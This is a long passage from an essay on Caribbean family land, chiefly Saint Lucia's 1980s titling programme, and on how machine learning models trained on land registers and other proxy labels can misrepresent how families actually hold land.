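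People don't treat all social categories alike. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, 2025) reports four studies in which participants counted shells and cigarettes as money only while a society used them as currency. But many went on calling official notes and coins money after they had stopped working as currency. Similarly, some people may still call the dead woman the owner because an official document made her one, even though she no longer decides anything, and a language model would learn from what they write.

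One reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that do not depend on the person using them. Another replied that after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never married, while others would say they had. A clerk and a cousin could likewise know all the same facts about a parcel and still disagree about who owns it.

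Getting a model to report more of what it represents would not settle that disagreement. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to concrete questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The question "If a cousin from Bradford started building next month, would the residents object?" fits that description better than "Who owns the parcel?"

### Do networks have ontologies?

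Some writers on alignment doubt that "ontology" is a good description of what neural networks contain. The word suggests that a network first sorts its input into objects and categories, and then reasons about them. If *x* is the input, *O* does the sorting and *R* does the reasoning, the output is:

*R*(*O*(*x*))

People often feel that they think this way, but networks may work differently. An image network passes a picture through many layers, and each may do some sorting and some reasoning, so there may be no point where the sorting ends. There may also be several places to divide the network, each giving a different ontology. If any division will do, saying that a network has an ontology means very little.

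A defender can adopt a looser standard and ask how many distinctions a network makes, without finding a clean boundary inside it. By this standard, even a light sensor makes a distinction, between bright and dark. This is enough to ask whether a model distinguishes family land from ordinary co-ownership, but it may not be enough for a direct translator, which needs something definite to translate.

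Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They assume a simple probabilistic model because a reliable method should at least work in that case. But they expect real systems to be messier, perhaps with different models for different situations, and they worry most about concepts that a human would not recognise as abstractions.

A language model's answer about family land may depend on whether a user asks in an ethnographer's terms or a form's. If nothing connects what the model learned from ethnographies with what it learned from forms, it has no single view of the parcel for a reporter to translate. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty would not apply either, because they assume that a system has one model of the world. Researchers can check for this problem by asking a model about the same parcel in both sets of terms.

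## Does practice come to match the record once land is titled?

Saint Lucia is one of the best tests of the economists' prediction that families will come to hold land as the register describes it. In the 1980s its government surveyed and registered almost every parcel outside the forest reserve. If the prediction is right, the amount of family land should have fallen afterwards as holders saw the benefits of individual title, and heirs should have registered each inheritance.

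Family land had some support in Saint Lucian law before the programme began. The island passed from France to Britain in 1814 but kept a civil code of French origin, which let all of a person's children inherit land and keep it undivided. But at first only legitimate children could inherit from a parent who left no will, according to Alberto Vargas and David Stanfield in a chapter of Williams (2003), *Land in the Caribbean*.

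The Organization of American States (OAS) explains that the old register listed deeds under the names of the people who signed them, with no proper index of parcels, and that many inheritances produced no deed.

### The Morne Panache pilot

In August 1982 the Ministry of Agriculture's Land Reform Unit and the OAS began a pilot around Morne Panache, on about 1,500 acres of the Mabouya Valley. They had hoped to issue titles and resettle farmers. But the legislature was still debating the new land laws, and the government had too little land there to share out, so they surveyed parcels and collected claims instead.

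In 28 weeks the surveyors marked out 98 parcels, covering 350 acres, and 16 of the parcels had more than one claimant. The OAS thought 16 was probably an undercount, because the team often could not match a claim to a parcel. According to the OAS's *Morne Panache pilot project field activities*, most claimants could not find their land on a map. They described it by naming an estate that no longer existed, or a neighbour who might have gone by several names. Some people refused to file a claim because they had no papers, even though the staff encouraged them to file. Where neighbours could not agree on a boundary, the surveyors sometimes cut two lines through the bush and sometimes cut none.

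A survey of 300 heads of household also found many disputes. The 160 who held land in the area owned 170 parcels alone or as family land, and about a third of those parcels were in dispute. Two of the disputes had lasted twenty years, and some people seemed to have inherited a dispute along with the land. The disputes included boundary arguments between neighbours as well as quarrels within families.

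People gave the pilot's researchers different rules for family land. Most said all children inherit equally, but several thought children born outside marriage should get much less or that their parents should provide for them separately. Some said land became family land after one inheritance, and others said it took at least two generations. People also disagreed about whether land a parent had bought became family land when the parent died.

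They agreed more about crops. Each heir had the use of a particular part of the land, and no heir could harvest what another had planted without permission. The OAS noted that this contradicted several earlier researchers. It also complicates the account from Jamaica, where absent relatives come home and pick fruit, though perhaps the rule depends on who planted the tree.

Even the survey's categories overlapped. Of the 300 respondents, 115 had their house on someone else's land "by permission" and about 48 had theirs on family land. But some of those giving permission were relatives letting a younger family member build on their share. A dataset made from these answers would put two cousins in similar positions into different classes because they described the arrangement differently.

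Most people thought titling was necessary and overdue, but one elderly man warned that "papers don't change the attitude and behaviour of people", and his prediction proved fairly accurate. The pilot team advised that any national programme should be flexible about custom and divide family land only case by case, because what the heirs considered fair depended on the size of the holding, the number of claimants and how well they got on.

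### Titling the whole island

The national programme began with money from USAID, the American aid agency, and a new set of land laws. Officials would declare an area open for adjudication, survey every parcel in it and invite everyone with an interest to make a claim. An adjudication officer settled disputes, and the losing side could appeal to a tribunal and then to a court. The register for that area then opened.

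The work went quickly. By October 1986, 21 months into a three-year contract, an American mapping company had surveyed and recorded 17,491 parcels. When the programme finished in December 1987, the register held 33,287 parcels. Each parcel cost about $250, several times the $20 to $60 average in early programmes elsewhere.

Adjudication officers held only 914 hearings, fewer than three for every 100 parcels, although 16 of the pilot's 98 parcels had rival claimants. Field teams had settled many disputes before they reached a hearing. But the low number of hearings is weak evidence of agreement, because relatives abroad who never heard about the programme could not object. Officials told Griffith-Charles and colleagues that titling exercises in the Caribbean may never feel finished, because people keep arriving from abroad to claim their land long after the work ends.

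The government had also planned to change practice directly by creating 450 individual smallholdings from family land. One heir would buy out the others with a ten-year mortgage from the Saint Lucia Development Bank, at 11 to 13% interest. The mortgage would cover 80% of the price of a holding worth up to $20,000, and the buyer's own share of the land would count towards the other 20%. The other heirs would receive cash and government debentures, a kind of bond.

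This would have been hard for a large family. If the invented parcel had been worth $20,000, an heir would have needed a $4,000 deposit. Her 1/27 share would have covered about $741, leaving $3,259 to find in cash. The OAS put the loan repayments at about 7,000 Eastern Caribbean dollars (roughly US$2,700) a year, which poorer farmers could not have afforded.

The government dropped the plan, partly for lack of money. A banana-replanting scheme was supposed to provide $400,000 of the budget of about $1.5 million, but it did not go ahead as planned. The OAS considered the cultural obstacles more fundamental. Many heirs wanted to keep their rights for the independence and long-term security they gave, and the plan's prices did not reflect this. The plan was also small. The 1986 farm census counted 6,132 parcels of family land, so 450 new holdings would not have changed land tenure much overall.

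### How family land entered the new register

Without the buy-out plan, the adjudication officers had to put family land on the register as they found it. The Land Tenure Center at the University of Wisconsin checked a sample of 189 parcels from four parts of the island, and Vargas and Stanfield report the results:

| Entry in the register | Parcels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | 70 | 37.0% |
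| Owners in common | 61 | 32.3% |
| The heirs of a dead person | 49 | 25.9% |
| Joint owners | 2 | 1.1% |
| Unclear or multiple | 7 | 3.7% |

The parcels listed under heirs are clearly family land, but some of those listed under owners in common could be too. The Center therefore assumed that two owners in common were a married couple, and counted parcels with more than two as family land. By this rule of thumb, 61 of the 184 parcels, or about 33%, were family land. In Choiseul, in the south-west, the figure was 56%.

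This guess is reasonable but risky to use as a label. It would count two sisters who inherited from their mother as a married couple, and three unrelated business partners as a family. It would also miss family land that the officers had entered in one person's name.

An officer who reached the invented parcel in 1986 could have entered it in at least three ways:

- **"The heirs of" the first holder.** This keeps the family together but does not say who belongs to it.
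- **27 proprietors in common.** The adjudication law, in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), tells the officer to record each co-owner's share, so everyone would get 1/27.
- **One resident as sole owner.** According to the Attorney General's Chambers, the officer must record as owner a person who has possessed a parcel openly and without interruption for 30 years.

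The law gave absent cousins some protection against the third entry. The resident's possession counted as theirs if the officer could see from the family relationship that she was holding the land on their behalf, but the officer first had to know that they existed.

People who could not yet prove ownership could get a provisional title, which recorded when their possession began and could become absolute later. About half of the family land parcels received absolute titles. Vargas and Stanfield concluded that the programme had made ownership more secure for about 20% of claimants. Most of the others either already had good documents or still had many of the same problems.

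The new law also created the trust for sale, a way to sell family land. The register names one or a few trustees, who can sell or mortgage the whole parcel. They owe the other heirs a share of the proceeds, but a buyer gets good title even if some heirs refused or were never asked. In the invented family, one resident could sell the land for $108,000 and would owe each of her 26 cousins $4,000.

The trust for sale makes family land easier to sell by overriding the rule that nobody may sell without everyone's agreement. The Center found that it was hard to apply and that families and lawyers resisted it as unfair, and advised the government to reconsider it or drop it. Yet Vargas and Stanfield also write that trustees have sold many properties since the law passed, though they give no number. Both could be true if some families found it useful and most did not. A trust for sale could also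 mislead a model trained on the register, because the person with the power to sell is not the only person with a right to the land.

Parliament added to the confusion in early 1987 by removing a clause that had given the new registration law priority over older laws. For a time, lawyers were unsure whether the registration law or the Civil Code governed a family's land.

### Claims that registration wiped out

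Adjudication is supposed to identify existing rights without changing them, but in Saint Lucia it also ended rights that nobody claimed in time. The Caribbean Court of Justice's decision in *David Phillip v Joseph Phillip* (2024) shows how severe the effect could be.

Joseph Phillip became the registered owner of a piece of land in 1986. In 2012 he sued to remove David Phillip, who had by then occupied it for 26 years. Under the Civil Code, a person can acquire land by prescription, which in this case requires 30 years of sole and undisturbed possession. David Phillip said the people before him had possessed the land for 72 years when it entered the register. But none of them had made a claim during the titling programme. The court held that registration had extinguished any right they had and that a new 30-year period could begin only in 1986, which left David Phillip four years short.

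Even an owner with a proper deed could lose the land this way if someone else claimed and registered it. A person who had been on a parcel for ten years could keep those ten years by registering a provisional title, and then need only another twenty. If he did not register and someone else did, he lost all ten. The court reasoned that the register would be of little use if people could ignore the titling programme and produce old claims later.

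The order against the occupier, David Phillip, allowed the registered owner to destroy any buildings on the land, according to The Voice's *CCJ affirms first registration wipes out prescription to land in Saint Lucia* (2024). The same principle would probably defeat the claim of an absent cousin whose relatives had registered family land in one resident's name. An entry for "the heirs of" the ancestor would have preserved her claim even if no one knew her name.

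A regulation published by the Attorney General's Chambers lets former owners and heirs apply for land that the programme registered as Crown land. They have to produce evidence of title, such as a court order dividing the land, which many families on family land would not have.

Justice Barrow, who wrote the lead judgment, said the case marked "the end of an era", because first registration was largely over by 1987 and no new disputes about it could arise. But the register may still differ from the law, because rights by prescription can bind registered land without appearing in the register. Someone who has occupied a parcel undisturbed since 1987 could have completed a new 30-year prescription period in 2017, even though the register still lists another owner.

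### What families did after 1987

These rulings made the record powerful in court, but they did not make families follow it. The farm censuses of 1986 and 1996 asked how farmers held each parcel:

| Tenure | 1986 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Family land | 6,132 (45.3%) | 7,094 (45.9%) |
| Owned | 3,611 (26.7%) | 4,701 (30.4%) |
| Rented from a private owner | 1,717 (12.7%) | 1,558 (10.1%) |
| Squatting | 1,470 (10.8%) | 1,013 (6.6%) |

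Individual ownership's share grew, as the economists would expect, but it did so while squatting and private renting declined and family land held steady. The number of family land parcels even rose by 16%. The censuses covered only farms, and the first took place while the programme was still under way, so they cannot isolate its effect. They do show that family land had not shrunk ten years later, despite the titling.

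In 1992 the sociologist Veronica Dujon surveyed 87 holdings in Micoud and Choiseul. She wanted to include a group of farmers who had turned family land into individual freehold through the programme, but found only one such farmer. She also found no active open market in land and did not expect one soon. Dujon concluded that family land lasted because it protected farmers from unstable markets, and that there was no good evidence for the usual claim that it led to insecurity and low investment.

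The Wisconsin researchers gave the economists slightly more support. They found that investment was lower on family land, although farmers were using almost three quarters of all parcels to most of their potential. Rented parcels did worst on flexibility of use and soil conservation. The researchers collected these figures as the programme ended, so they could describe the starting point but not yet measure the programme's effects. USAID's 1988 completion report recommended a follow-up study about four years later, but Vargas and Stanfield found no evidence of one. Walters's later comparison found that tenure only weakly predicted how farmers used their land.

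Eighteen years after Saint Lucia's programme ended, Barnes and Griffith-Charles (2007) found that titling had not been enough to create and sustain a lively formal land market. They also found that titled land was reverting to informal tenure, mainly because heirs did not register inheritances. Saint Lucia was a good test case because most people considered the programme a success and it had covered the whole island, so an incomplete register could not explain these problems.

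A table in Griffith-Charles (2010), *Good Governance and Natural Resources Tenure in the Caribbean Subregion*, lists Saint Lucia as 100% registered, 100% mapped and 45% informal. These figures are compatible because a parcel can have a number, a boundary and an owner in the register while a family holds it by other rules. The 45% is close to the census figure for family land and may come from it, so it should not count as separate evidence.

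The Praslin titles, still in the names of long-dead ancestors, fit this pattern. Griffith-Charles and colleagues report that officials in Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent thought the state had little access to family land or control over it. Planning authorities could not decide whom to penalise for breaking building rules on it, since nobody seemed to hold the legal title.

The programme partly succeeded. In 2010, Griffith-Charles praised Saint Lucia for titling land in names such as "heirs of Smith", which gave families security and let them keep a form of tenure they valued. The programme also replaced vague descriptions with maps; before it, only 20% of the sampled parcels had an adequate survey plan. It failed mainly at turning family land into individual property, which many families had never wanted.

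### Evidence from other countries

The strongest Caribbean evidence for the economists comes from Trinidad and Tobago, where deeds and titles have existed side by side since 1889. Griffith-Charles (2007), in *The Relative Efficacy of Deed and Title Registration Procedures*, compared the two systems from 1991 to 2001 and found more sales and more mortgages per parcel under title. Titled land sold for less on average, so a concentration of titles in rich areas probably doesn't explain the difference.

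But nobody knew how many parcels each system contained, so Griffith-Charles used estimates of 250,000 under deeds and 50,000 under title. If 80,000 parcels were under title, the rate of sales on titled land would be 37.5% lower. She also noted that people may leave more deals on deed land unregistered, because skipping registration weakens their legal position less there. If so, owners of titled land may simply register more of their sales.

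Owners had little interest in converting their deeds to titles. By one estimate, only about 3,000 parcels had moved from deeds to title in roughly a century. Converting was slow and expensive, and the savings came later, when the owner sold or mortgaged the land. Few people deal in the same parcel often enough to recover the expense.

Wider reviews find that titling can bring benefits, but not everywhere. Lawry and colleagues' systematic review (2014) covered 20 quantitative studies of programmes that recognised land rights in developing countries. Farmers in Latin America and Asia gained a great deal in productivity or income, while farmers in Africa gained much less. The gains seemed to come from farmers feeling more secure and investing more. The review found no evidence that they came from credit, the most famous part of the case for titles. The regions probably differed partly because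 many African farmers already had fairly secure customary rights, so a document added less.

Agyei-Holmes and colleagues (2020) studied a land titling pilot in the Central Region of Ghana. They compared households on either side of the programme's boundary, who should have been similar apart from the programme, and surveyed them three times over six years. The programme registered people's land, but farmers did not invest more in it or borrow more, although supporters of titling had predicted both. They spent less time farming, and some turned to other work. Women's business profits rose considerably.

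Some of the best results come from Rwanda, where Ali, Deininger and Goldstein (2014) used a similar boundary comparison about two and a half years after the pilots. Households whose land had been registered invested much more in protecting their soil, especially households headed by women. Legally married women also gained better access to land, and families recorded inheritance rights without favouring sons. Land sales fell, which eased fears that poor people would sell their land as soon as they had title. The gains for women suggest that the programme reached people whose tenure had been insecure.

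Two and a half years is too short to see whether the records will stay accurate, however, because few of the people on a new register will have died by then. A finding that titling increases investment soon after registration is therefore consistent with a finding that, 18 years later, the register no longer names the right people.

Reversion also happens where the land is urban and families hold it individually. Gutierrez and Molina (2020) studied titled homes in poor urban areas of Peru, where people were failing to register later transactions. After Peru abolished a simplified registry for these neighbourhoods, people became less likely to register their transactions. This is better evidence about causes than the Saint Lucian case, because the procedure changed suddenly but the homes and their owners did not. In South Africa, *Land registration use* (2013) looked at buyers in a subsidised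 housing estate deciding whether to register their purchases. Those who do not register risk eviction by the previous owner or the state, and the register keeps showing the wrong owner.

### Why heirs do or do not register

These results are easier to reconcile if getting a title and keeping it current are separate decisions. In a large titling programme, officials come to the village and the state or a donor pays most of the cost. After a death, the heirs have to go to the officials to update the title and pay the cost themselves.

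Holders of family land have agreed not to sell it, so they have little reason to keep the register current, which mostly helps people who want to sell or borrow. In the Morne Panache survey, almost 84% of the people asked had never sold any land. Even where Saint Lucian parcels had deeds, owners had used only about 20% of them as security for loans when the programme ended.

Sharing the land makes the problem worse. Suppose that registering an inheritance would cost the invented family $2,000 and bring it $5,400 in benefits. The family would gain overall, but each of the 27 heirs would receive only $200 of the benefit, so none would want to pay the $2,000 alone. Splitting the bill would cost each heir about $74, but someone would have to collect the money from 22 relatives who live elsewhere.

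A lower fee would help, but the heirs may also be reluctant to register because the form would turn their equal rights into shares that anyone could sell. If so, they might leave the land in their great-grandmother's name even if registration were free. Peru's experience shows that the procedure matters when people already hold land much as the register describes it. On family land, the inheritance rule also has to fit how the family holds it.

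An entry such as "heirs of Smith" names the ancestor but, like a group entry in the LADM, doesn't identify the heirs. Griffith-Charles suggested in 2021 that governments should first decide what a register is for, then collect only the information needed for that purpose. The ancestor's name is enough for a register meant to stop the state from evicting a family, but a register meant to support mortgages needs more detail.

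How secure people were before titling also matters. In Morne Panache, informants ranked family land below freehold and renting for security, so a title could have helped somewhat. They also said that a lot depended on whether the people involved were on good terms. A title can protect a farmer against a stranger's claim, but it is less useful against a brother named in the same entry.

### How old is a register entry?

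An island can be "100% registered" even if many of its entries are out of date, because the figure only measures how many parcels have an entry. Its registry may therefore be less suitable as training data than it sounds.

A rough calculation shows how quickly names can go out of date. Assume that every named owner was correct in 1987, that each year 2% of parcels pass to heirs because an owner dies, and that nobody ever goes back to correct an inheritance that the heirs failed to register. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is not sensitive to the exact rate:

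| Inheritances that heirs register | Correct owner after 18 years | Correct owner after 39 years, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 68% |
| 10% | 72% | 49% |

A check soon after the programme would have found almost nothing wrong in any of the three cases. A developer who read such a check and trained on the 2026 register would be relying on a test of different data. Entries for "the heirs of" somebody would not go out of date in this way, because they never named a living person.

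Removing old entries could make the training data worse. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 parcels, 450 are family land, about the same proportion as on Saint Lucian farms. In the past ten years, 10% of the family land and 40% of the rest have had a new entry. If the developer keeps only parcels with a recent entry, 45 parcels of family land and 220 others remain. Family land falls from 45% of the data to 17%. The remaining names are more reliable, but the model now learns mainly from families who sell, borrow or go to court, because those events produce entries.

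The entry's date can also mislead. An old entry may be correct because the owner is still alive, and a new one may record a trustee or a single heir who registered before the others. The Wisconsin researchers recommended linking the land register to the register of deaths, which would show which owners had died but not who had inherited from them.

Other records of family land also go out of date. The most recent estimate that Griffith-Charles and colleagues could find for Layou, in Saint Vincent, was from 1987, when a third of the town was family land. They could not tell whether the proportion had since risen or fallen. In a dataset that omits the date, such a figure would appear to describe the town today.

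How much the gap between the record and practice matters depends on what the model is supposed to predict. The Saint Lucian register is a fairly good label for who would win a court case, since the courts have ruled that unregistered claims from before 1987 no longer count. It would have given the right answer about Joseph Phillip. It is a much worse label for who lives on the land, who expects to inherit it, or whose permission a cousin needs before she builds.

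## Do trained models inherit the record's categories?

Suppose 100 parcels have identical entries in a register, each naming one person as sole owner. For 60 parcels, this matches how the land is held in practice. The other 40 are family land that an adjudication officer entered in one relative's name. A model given only the entries has to produce the same answer for all 100. If that answer is always "sole owner", the model is 100% accurate when judged by the register but 60% accurate when judged by how people hold the land.

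More rows do not help. With 100,000 such parcels in the same proportions, the model would still be right about 60% of them. To see why, let *g* be the way a registrar turns a family's real situation *s* into a record, and let *f* be any model that reads the record. The model's answer is:

*f*(*g*(*s*))

If two situations produce the same record, then *g*(*s*₁) = *g*(*s*₂), so the model gives the same answer for both. This holds for every *f*, so a more capable model does no better.

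Correct labels aren't enough either. Suppose a researcher visits all 100 families and corrects the labels, but the model's input is still only the old entries. The model can learn that 40% of such parcels are family land, which would help a government estimate how common family land is, but it cannot identify which 40. If it answered "family land" for 40 parcels at random, it would get only 52 of the 100 right on average, fewer than the 60 it would get right by always answering "sole owner".

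### Breaking the tie

Another source of information can distinguish the family parcels from the others. Suppose aerial photographs show three or more houses on 30 of the 40 family parcels and on 6 of the other 60. Suppose also that interviews with residents correctly identify 38 of the family parcels and 57 of the others.

| What the model uses | Score against the register | Score against practice |
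|---|---|---|
| The entry only | 100% | 60% |
| The entry and the number of houses | 64% | 84% |
| The entry and an interview | 59% | 95% |

A developer who tested these three models against the register would choose the worst one. Training on the register has the same problem. If all 100 labels are "sole owner", the label doesn't vary with the number of houses, so training doesn't teach the model to use that number. The photographs help only if some of the labels are based on how people hold the property in practice.

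A second set of categories can also add information. *Complementarity in Social Measurement* (2026) considers acts such as clearing ancestral land for subsistence farming, clearing it for commercial logging, and building a house on communal village land. Each act is a definite fact, but statute, custom and religious law may classify it differently. Suppose a statute separates farming from logging, and custom separates ancestral land from village land. Someone who knows how both classify an act then knows more about it than someone who knows only one classification.

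Governments often already have records that disagree. In India, the map, the record of rights, the deed and actual possession often don't match for the same parcel, according to *The missing grammar of land governance* (Singh, 2026). Singh treats this as a problem because citizens experience it as delay, fraud or litigation, and warns that computerising unchecked records "merely gives inherited errors new authority". But the disagreement is a useful clue for a model. If the registered owner and the person living on the land have different names, the parcel may be family land. A developer who merges the records into one entry before training removes that clue.

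Written accounts contain more detail, but a model has to interpret them correctly. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures. It scored their answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the features a model reported that were really there) and recall (the share of the real features it found). Across 115 features, the best model averaged an F1 of 0.41, where 1 is perfect.

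The models did better on features that the texts described explicitly, such as dancing, than on those that required interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. The same may be true of land. An ethnographer usually states that a family buries its dead on a plot, but a reader may have to infer from several anecdotes that returning cousins are expected to ask first. The models also tended to report features that were absent, so they might report family land where there was none. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

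In *What AI Cannot Know*, Heeg and Kadir (2026) argue that some knowledge disappears when people turn it into data. One of their examples is a farmer who teaches his nephew to judge wet soil by pressing it in his hand. This objection is weaker for family land, because relatives can say who may build. But they may be unable to say in advance which house site would cause a quarrel.

### The health-cost case

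A well-known example of a model learning from the wrong label comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial tool to choose patients for extra help from nurses and doctors. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the tool predicted how much each person's care would cost.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for extra help. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

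The cause was unequal access to care, which led hospitals and insurers to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. On average, Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. The tool learned this spending pattern correctly. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), it predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a test against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

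This is strong evidence that a model can inherit a proxy's faults on a large scale. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. But the case differs from the 100 identical entries because the inputs contained a lot of information about illness, and the hospital had diagnoses and test results to check against. A better label could therefore fix much of the problem. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predicting cost alone reduced the bias by 84%. A land agency would usually have to visit the families to get a better label, and would still need an input that distinguished the parcels.

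Later work has looked at how to choose both labels and inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* applied a method called AEquity to the same problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. It compared three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The method identified the least biased label from this sample, about 3% of the data, but it could only compare outcomes already recorded.

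*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same hospital tool to study the choice of inputs. Adding an input can do harm when the label is a proxy. For example, people who live far from a hospital may visit it less and so cost less, even if they are just as ill. A model predicting cost would use distance to give them lower scores, and removing distance might make it better at finding the sick.

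Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that a model can be accurate, reproducible and fair by formal measures while its data misrepresent the people they describe. They name four ways this happens, and each has a counterpart in land records:

- **Proxy substitution:** cost stands in for medical need, as the recorded type of holding might stand in for whose consent a builder needs.
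- **Category misassignment:** the data put people in the wrong class, as when a clerk enters a family as tenants in common.
- **Label generation error:** a medical record may reflect who had a test instead of who was ill. Similarly, recent register entries come mainly from families who sell, borrow or go to court.
- **Descriptor sedimentation:** a label stays in use until people forget the circumstances that produced it. This could happen to "family land" too, if developers forget that a researcher chose the definition.

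### Wetlands that look unused

Models that classify satellite images do not depend on the register's fields, but they can still miss how people use land. In Southern Africa, farmers grow vegetables in the dry season in dimbas, small gardens within dambos. Dambos are shallow wetlands that are waterlogged for part of the year and also provide grazing.

Mungai, Portelli and Zhou (2026), in *Ground Truth and Local Roots*, explain why dambos are hard for mapping systems to handle. As the seasons change, a dambo can look like degraded shrubland, grassland or a fallow field. Many of the gardens are too small to show up in commonly used satellite images. Satellites also mostly cannot detect the hand-dug wells, the rotation of grazing or the farmers' choices about which plants to keep.

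Each difficulty needs a different kind of information. Images from several months might distinguish a dambo from a fallow field. Sharper images would help with small gardens, because a garden of 5 by 10 metres fills only half of a 10-metre pixel but covers the area of about five and a half 3-metre pixels. No image would show who may dig a well or when herders may bring in their cattle, so somebody would have to ask people about those rules.

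Governments and conservation projects use these maps, so if a map labels a dambo "unused", "degraded" or "low-productivity", officials may approve a project that damages the water supply and takes away the gardens. Mungai and colleagues call such errors "ontological failures", because the map's categories do not match how the farmers understand the land. Their short paper draws on fieldwork and interviews and is good evidence of how the error happens, but it does not measure how often any particular model makes it.

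States made similar judgments long before they had AI. *The Dispossessed* (2026), which examines large land deals in Africa, explains that customary land often depends on oral history and shifting boundaries, so governments could see it only as "empty", "idle" or "public". A model trained on old official maps could learn these categories. Its output might then look like independent satellite evidence, even though it only repeats the government's earlier judgment.

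A project in Bali suggests that local labels can help. Sughiarta, Kurnianingsih and colleagues (2024), in *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments*, point out that many large mapping models use categories mainly of interest in the Northern Hemisphere. Working with a Balinese foundation, they instead mapped the lands of the Indigenous People of Dalem Tamblingan using 20 categories, including agroforestry, in which farmers combine trees with crops and animals. A remote sensing expert helped identify examples of each category on a satellite image, and the team checked many of them on the ground.

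With these labels and 3-metre images, the best F1 scores for agroforestry were 0.224 for a random forest, 0.603 for a support vector machine and 0.820 for a U-Net neural network. The U-Net probably overestimated the area of agroforestry because it processed the image in patches larger than some of the plots. Still, models could learn the category once people had included it in the labels. Family land would be harder to identify, because a family plot may look the same from above as three neighbours' rented houses.

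### What AI does in land administration

*Towards intelligent land administration systems* (Hosseini, Atazadeh and Rajabifard, 2025) reviewed 244 papers on AI in land tenure, value, use and development. The review found many separate applications but concluded that AI had not yet reached its full potential in the field. Land agencies' data include survey plans, deeds, titles, appraisal reports and land use maps, which are also the obvious sources of labels. A model that estimates prices can learn from appraisals, and one that identifies owners can learn from titles.

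Such labels are only as accurate as the records. Hosseini and colleagues report that in 2017, only 47% of India's mutation records, which update the register after a land transfer, showed the current owner. A model that reproduced those records perfectly would name the wrong owner more than half the time. They argue for updating records in real time, which would help where the listed owner has died, but not where a family's ownership doesn't fit the form.

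AI works very well when the answer is in the document itself. California's property deeds contain old, now unenforceable clauses that barred people from living in a house because of their race. Santa Clara County needed to find these clauses in 5.2 million pages of records from 1907 to 1978. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a system that turns images of deeds into text and uses a language model to find the clauses. In a test on real deeds, it found 99% of the racial clauses and flagged nothing else.

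*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) tested six OpenAI models on a harder reading task, locating colonial grants from written summaries. The correct answers for the 43 test grants came from boundaries that a nonprofit had reconstructed from archives and that scholars had checked. These boundaries are a sensible label for where a grant lay, but even a perfect map of the grants would not show who else was using the land at the time.

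Officials in Savannah, Georgia, wanted help with vacant and abandoned properties. *Lessons from a human-in-the-loop machine learning approach* (2024) reports that a model could help find properties the city might acquire but was less useful for deciding how to acquire them. That decision depended on officials' knowledge of each neighbourhood, such as whether residents would accept a particular approach, which was hard to turn into data. The developers therefore limited the model to finding properties, which was a good way to avoid a misleading label. A land agency could similarly use a model to find parcels that may be family land and leave people to decide who belongs to the family.

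Caribbean governments are also digitising more of their land records. In August 2026, Trinidad and Tobago signed an agreement with the United Nations Development Programme to speed up this work, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Govt to digitise land systems and services* (2026). In November, the Jamaica Observer's *AI touted to speed up land registration in Caribbean* (2026) reported that Lily Dash, a property lawyer, had designed a system of AI agents for a Caribbean land registry. She said it could greatly shorten property transactions. Family land is rarely sold, so faster sales would do little for most families that hold it. If one relative has a title in her own name, faster sales could harm the other heirs, who would have less time to find out about a sale and object.

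Some companies that sell land data also doubt that AI should rely on public records alone. Russo (2026), in *AI-Searched Public Records Insufficient for Title Decision-Making*, reports on a study that compared AI searches of public records with examinations that also used a title plant, a private index of property documents. The study found the AI searches insufficient for deciding whether a title was good. It came from a company that sells title data and so had a commercial reason to reach this conclusion. A title plant would not help much with family land, because it adds documents but no oral history.

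### What language models say about ownership

No published study appears to have tested a language model directly on family land, customary tenure or heirs' property (the American term for a home that several heirs inherit without clearing the title). Related tests can suggest what might go wrong, but they cannot measure how often a model would misdescribe a Jamaican family's rules for its land.

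Most property benchmarks test knowledge of the formal system. *REAL* (Zhu and Han, 2025) uses 5,316 questions to test whether models can do the work of an estate agent. *MAWARITH* (2026) tests Islamic inheritance law in Arabic and marks each step of the reasoning. A model with a perfect score could work out what the law gives each heir, but could not tell from that whether the family had ever divided the land.

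*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, comes closer. In one dispute over family property, a good answer has to recognise the weight of a registered title, examine the basis for the registration, and consider a written agreement the family made in 2015. This rewards a model for looking beyond the register. But the case concerns a written agreement and state inheritance law, while most rules of family land are unwritten.

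The closest test of everyday judgments about ownership concerns objects. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models 42 ownership disputes, including one in which somebody makes a sword from another person's iron. For each dispute, the person or model divided 100 points among the claimants. On average, a model's answers matched a person's about as closely as two people's answers matched each other.

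However, the models agreed with one another much more than people did. People split into camps on 14 of the disputes, and the models on only 5. The models also divided ownership more evenly. When a couple disagreed about a tent that one of them had bought, one group of people gave the buyer all 100 points and another gave about half, while the models gave the buyer 70.

An even division is closer to the register's idea of tenants in common than to family land, because the 27 great-grandchildren in the invented family have equal rights but no shares. A model asked to divide 100 points among them could at best give 4 points each to 19 of them and 3 points each to the other 8. Like the share field in the invented register, the points leave no way to answer that nobody has a share.

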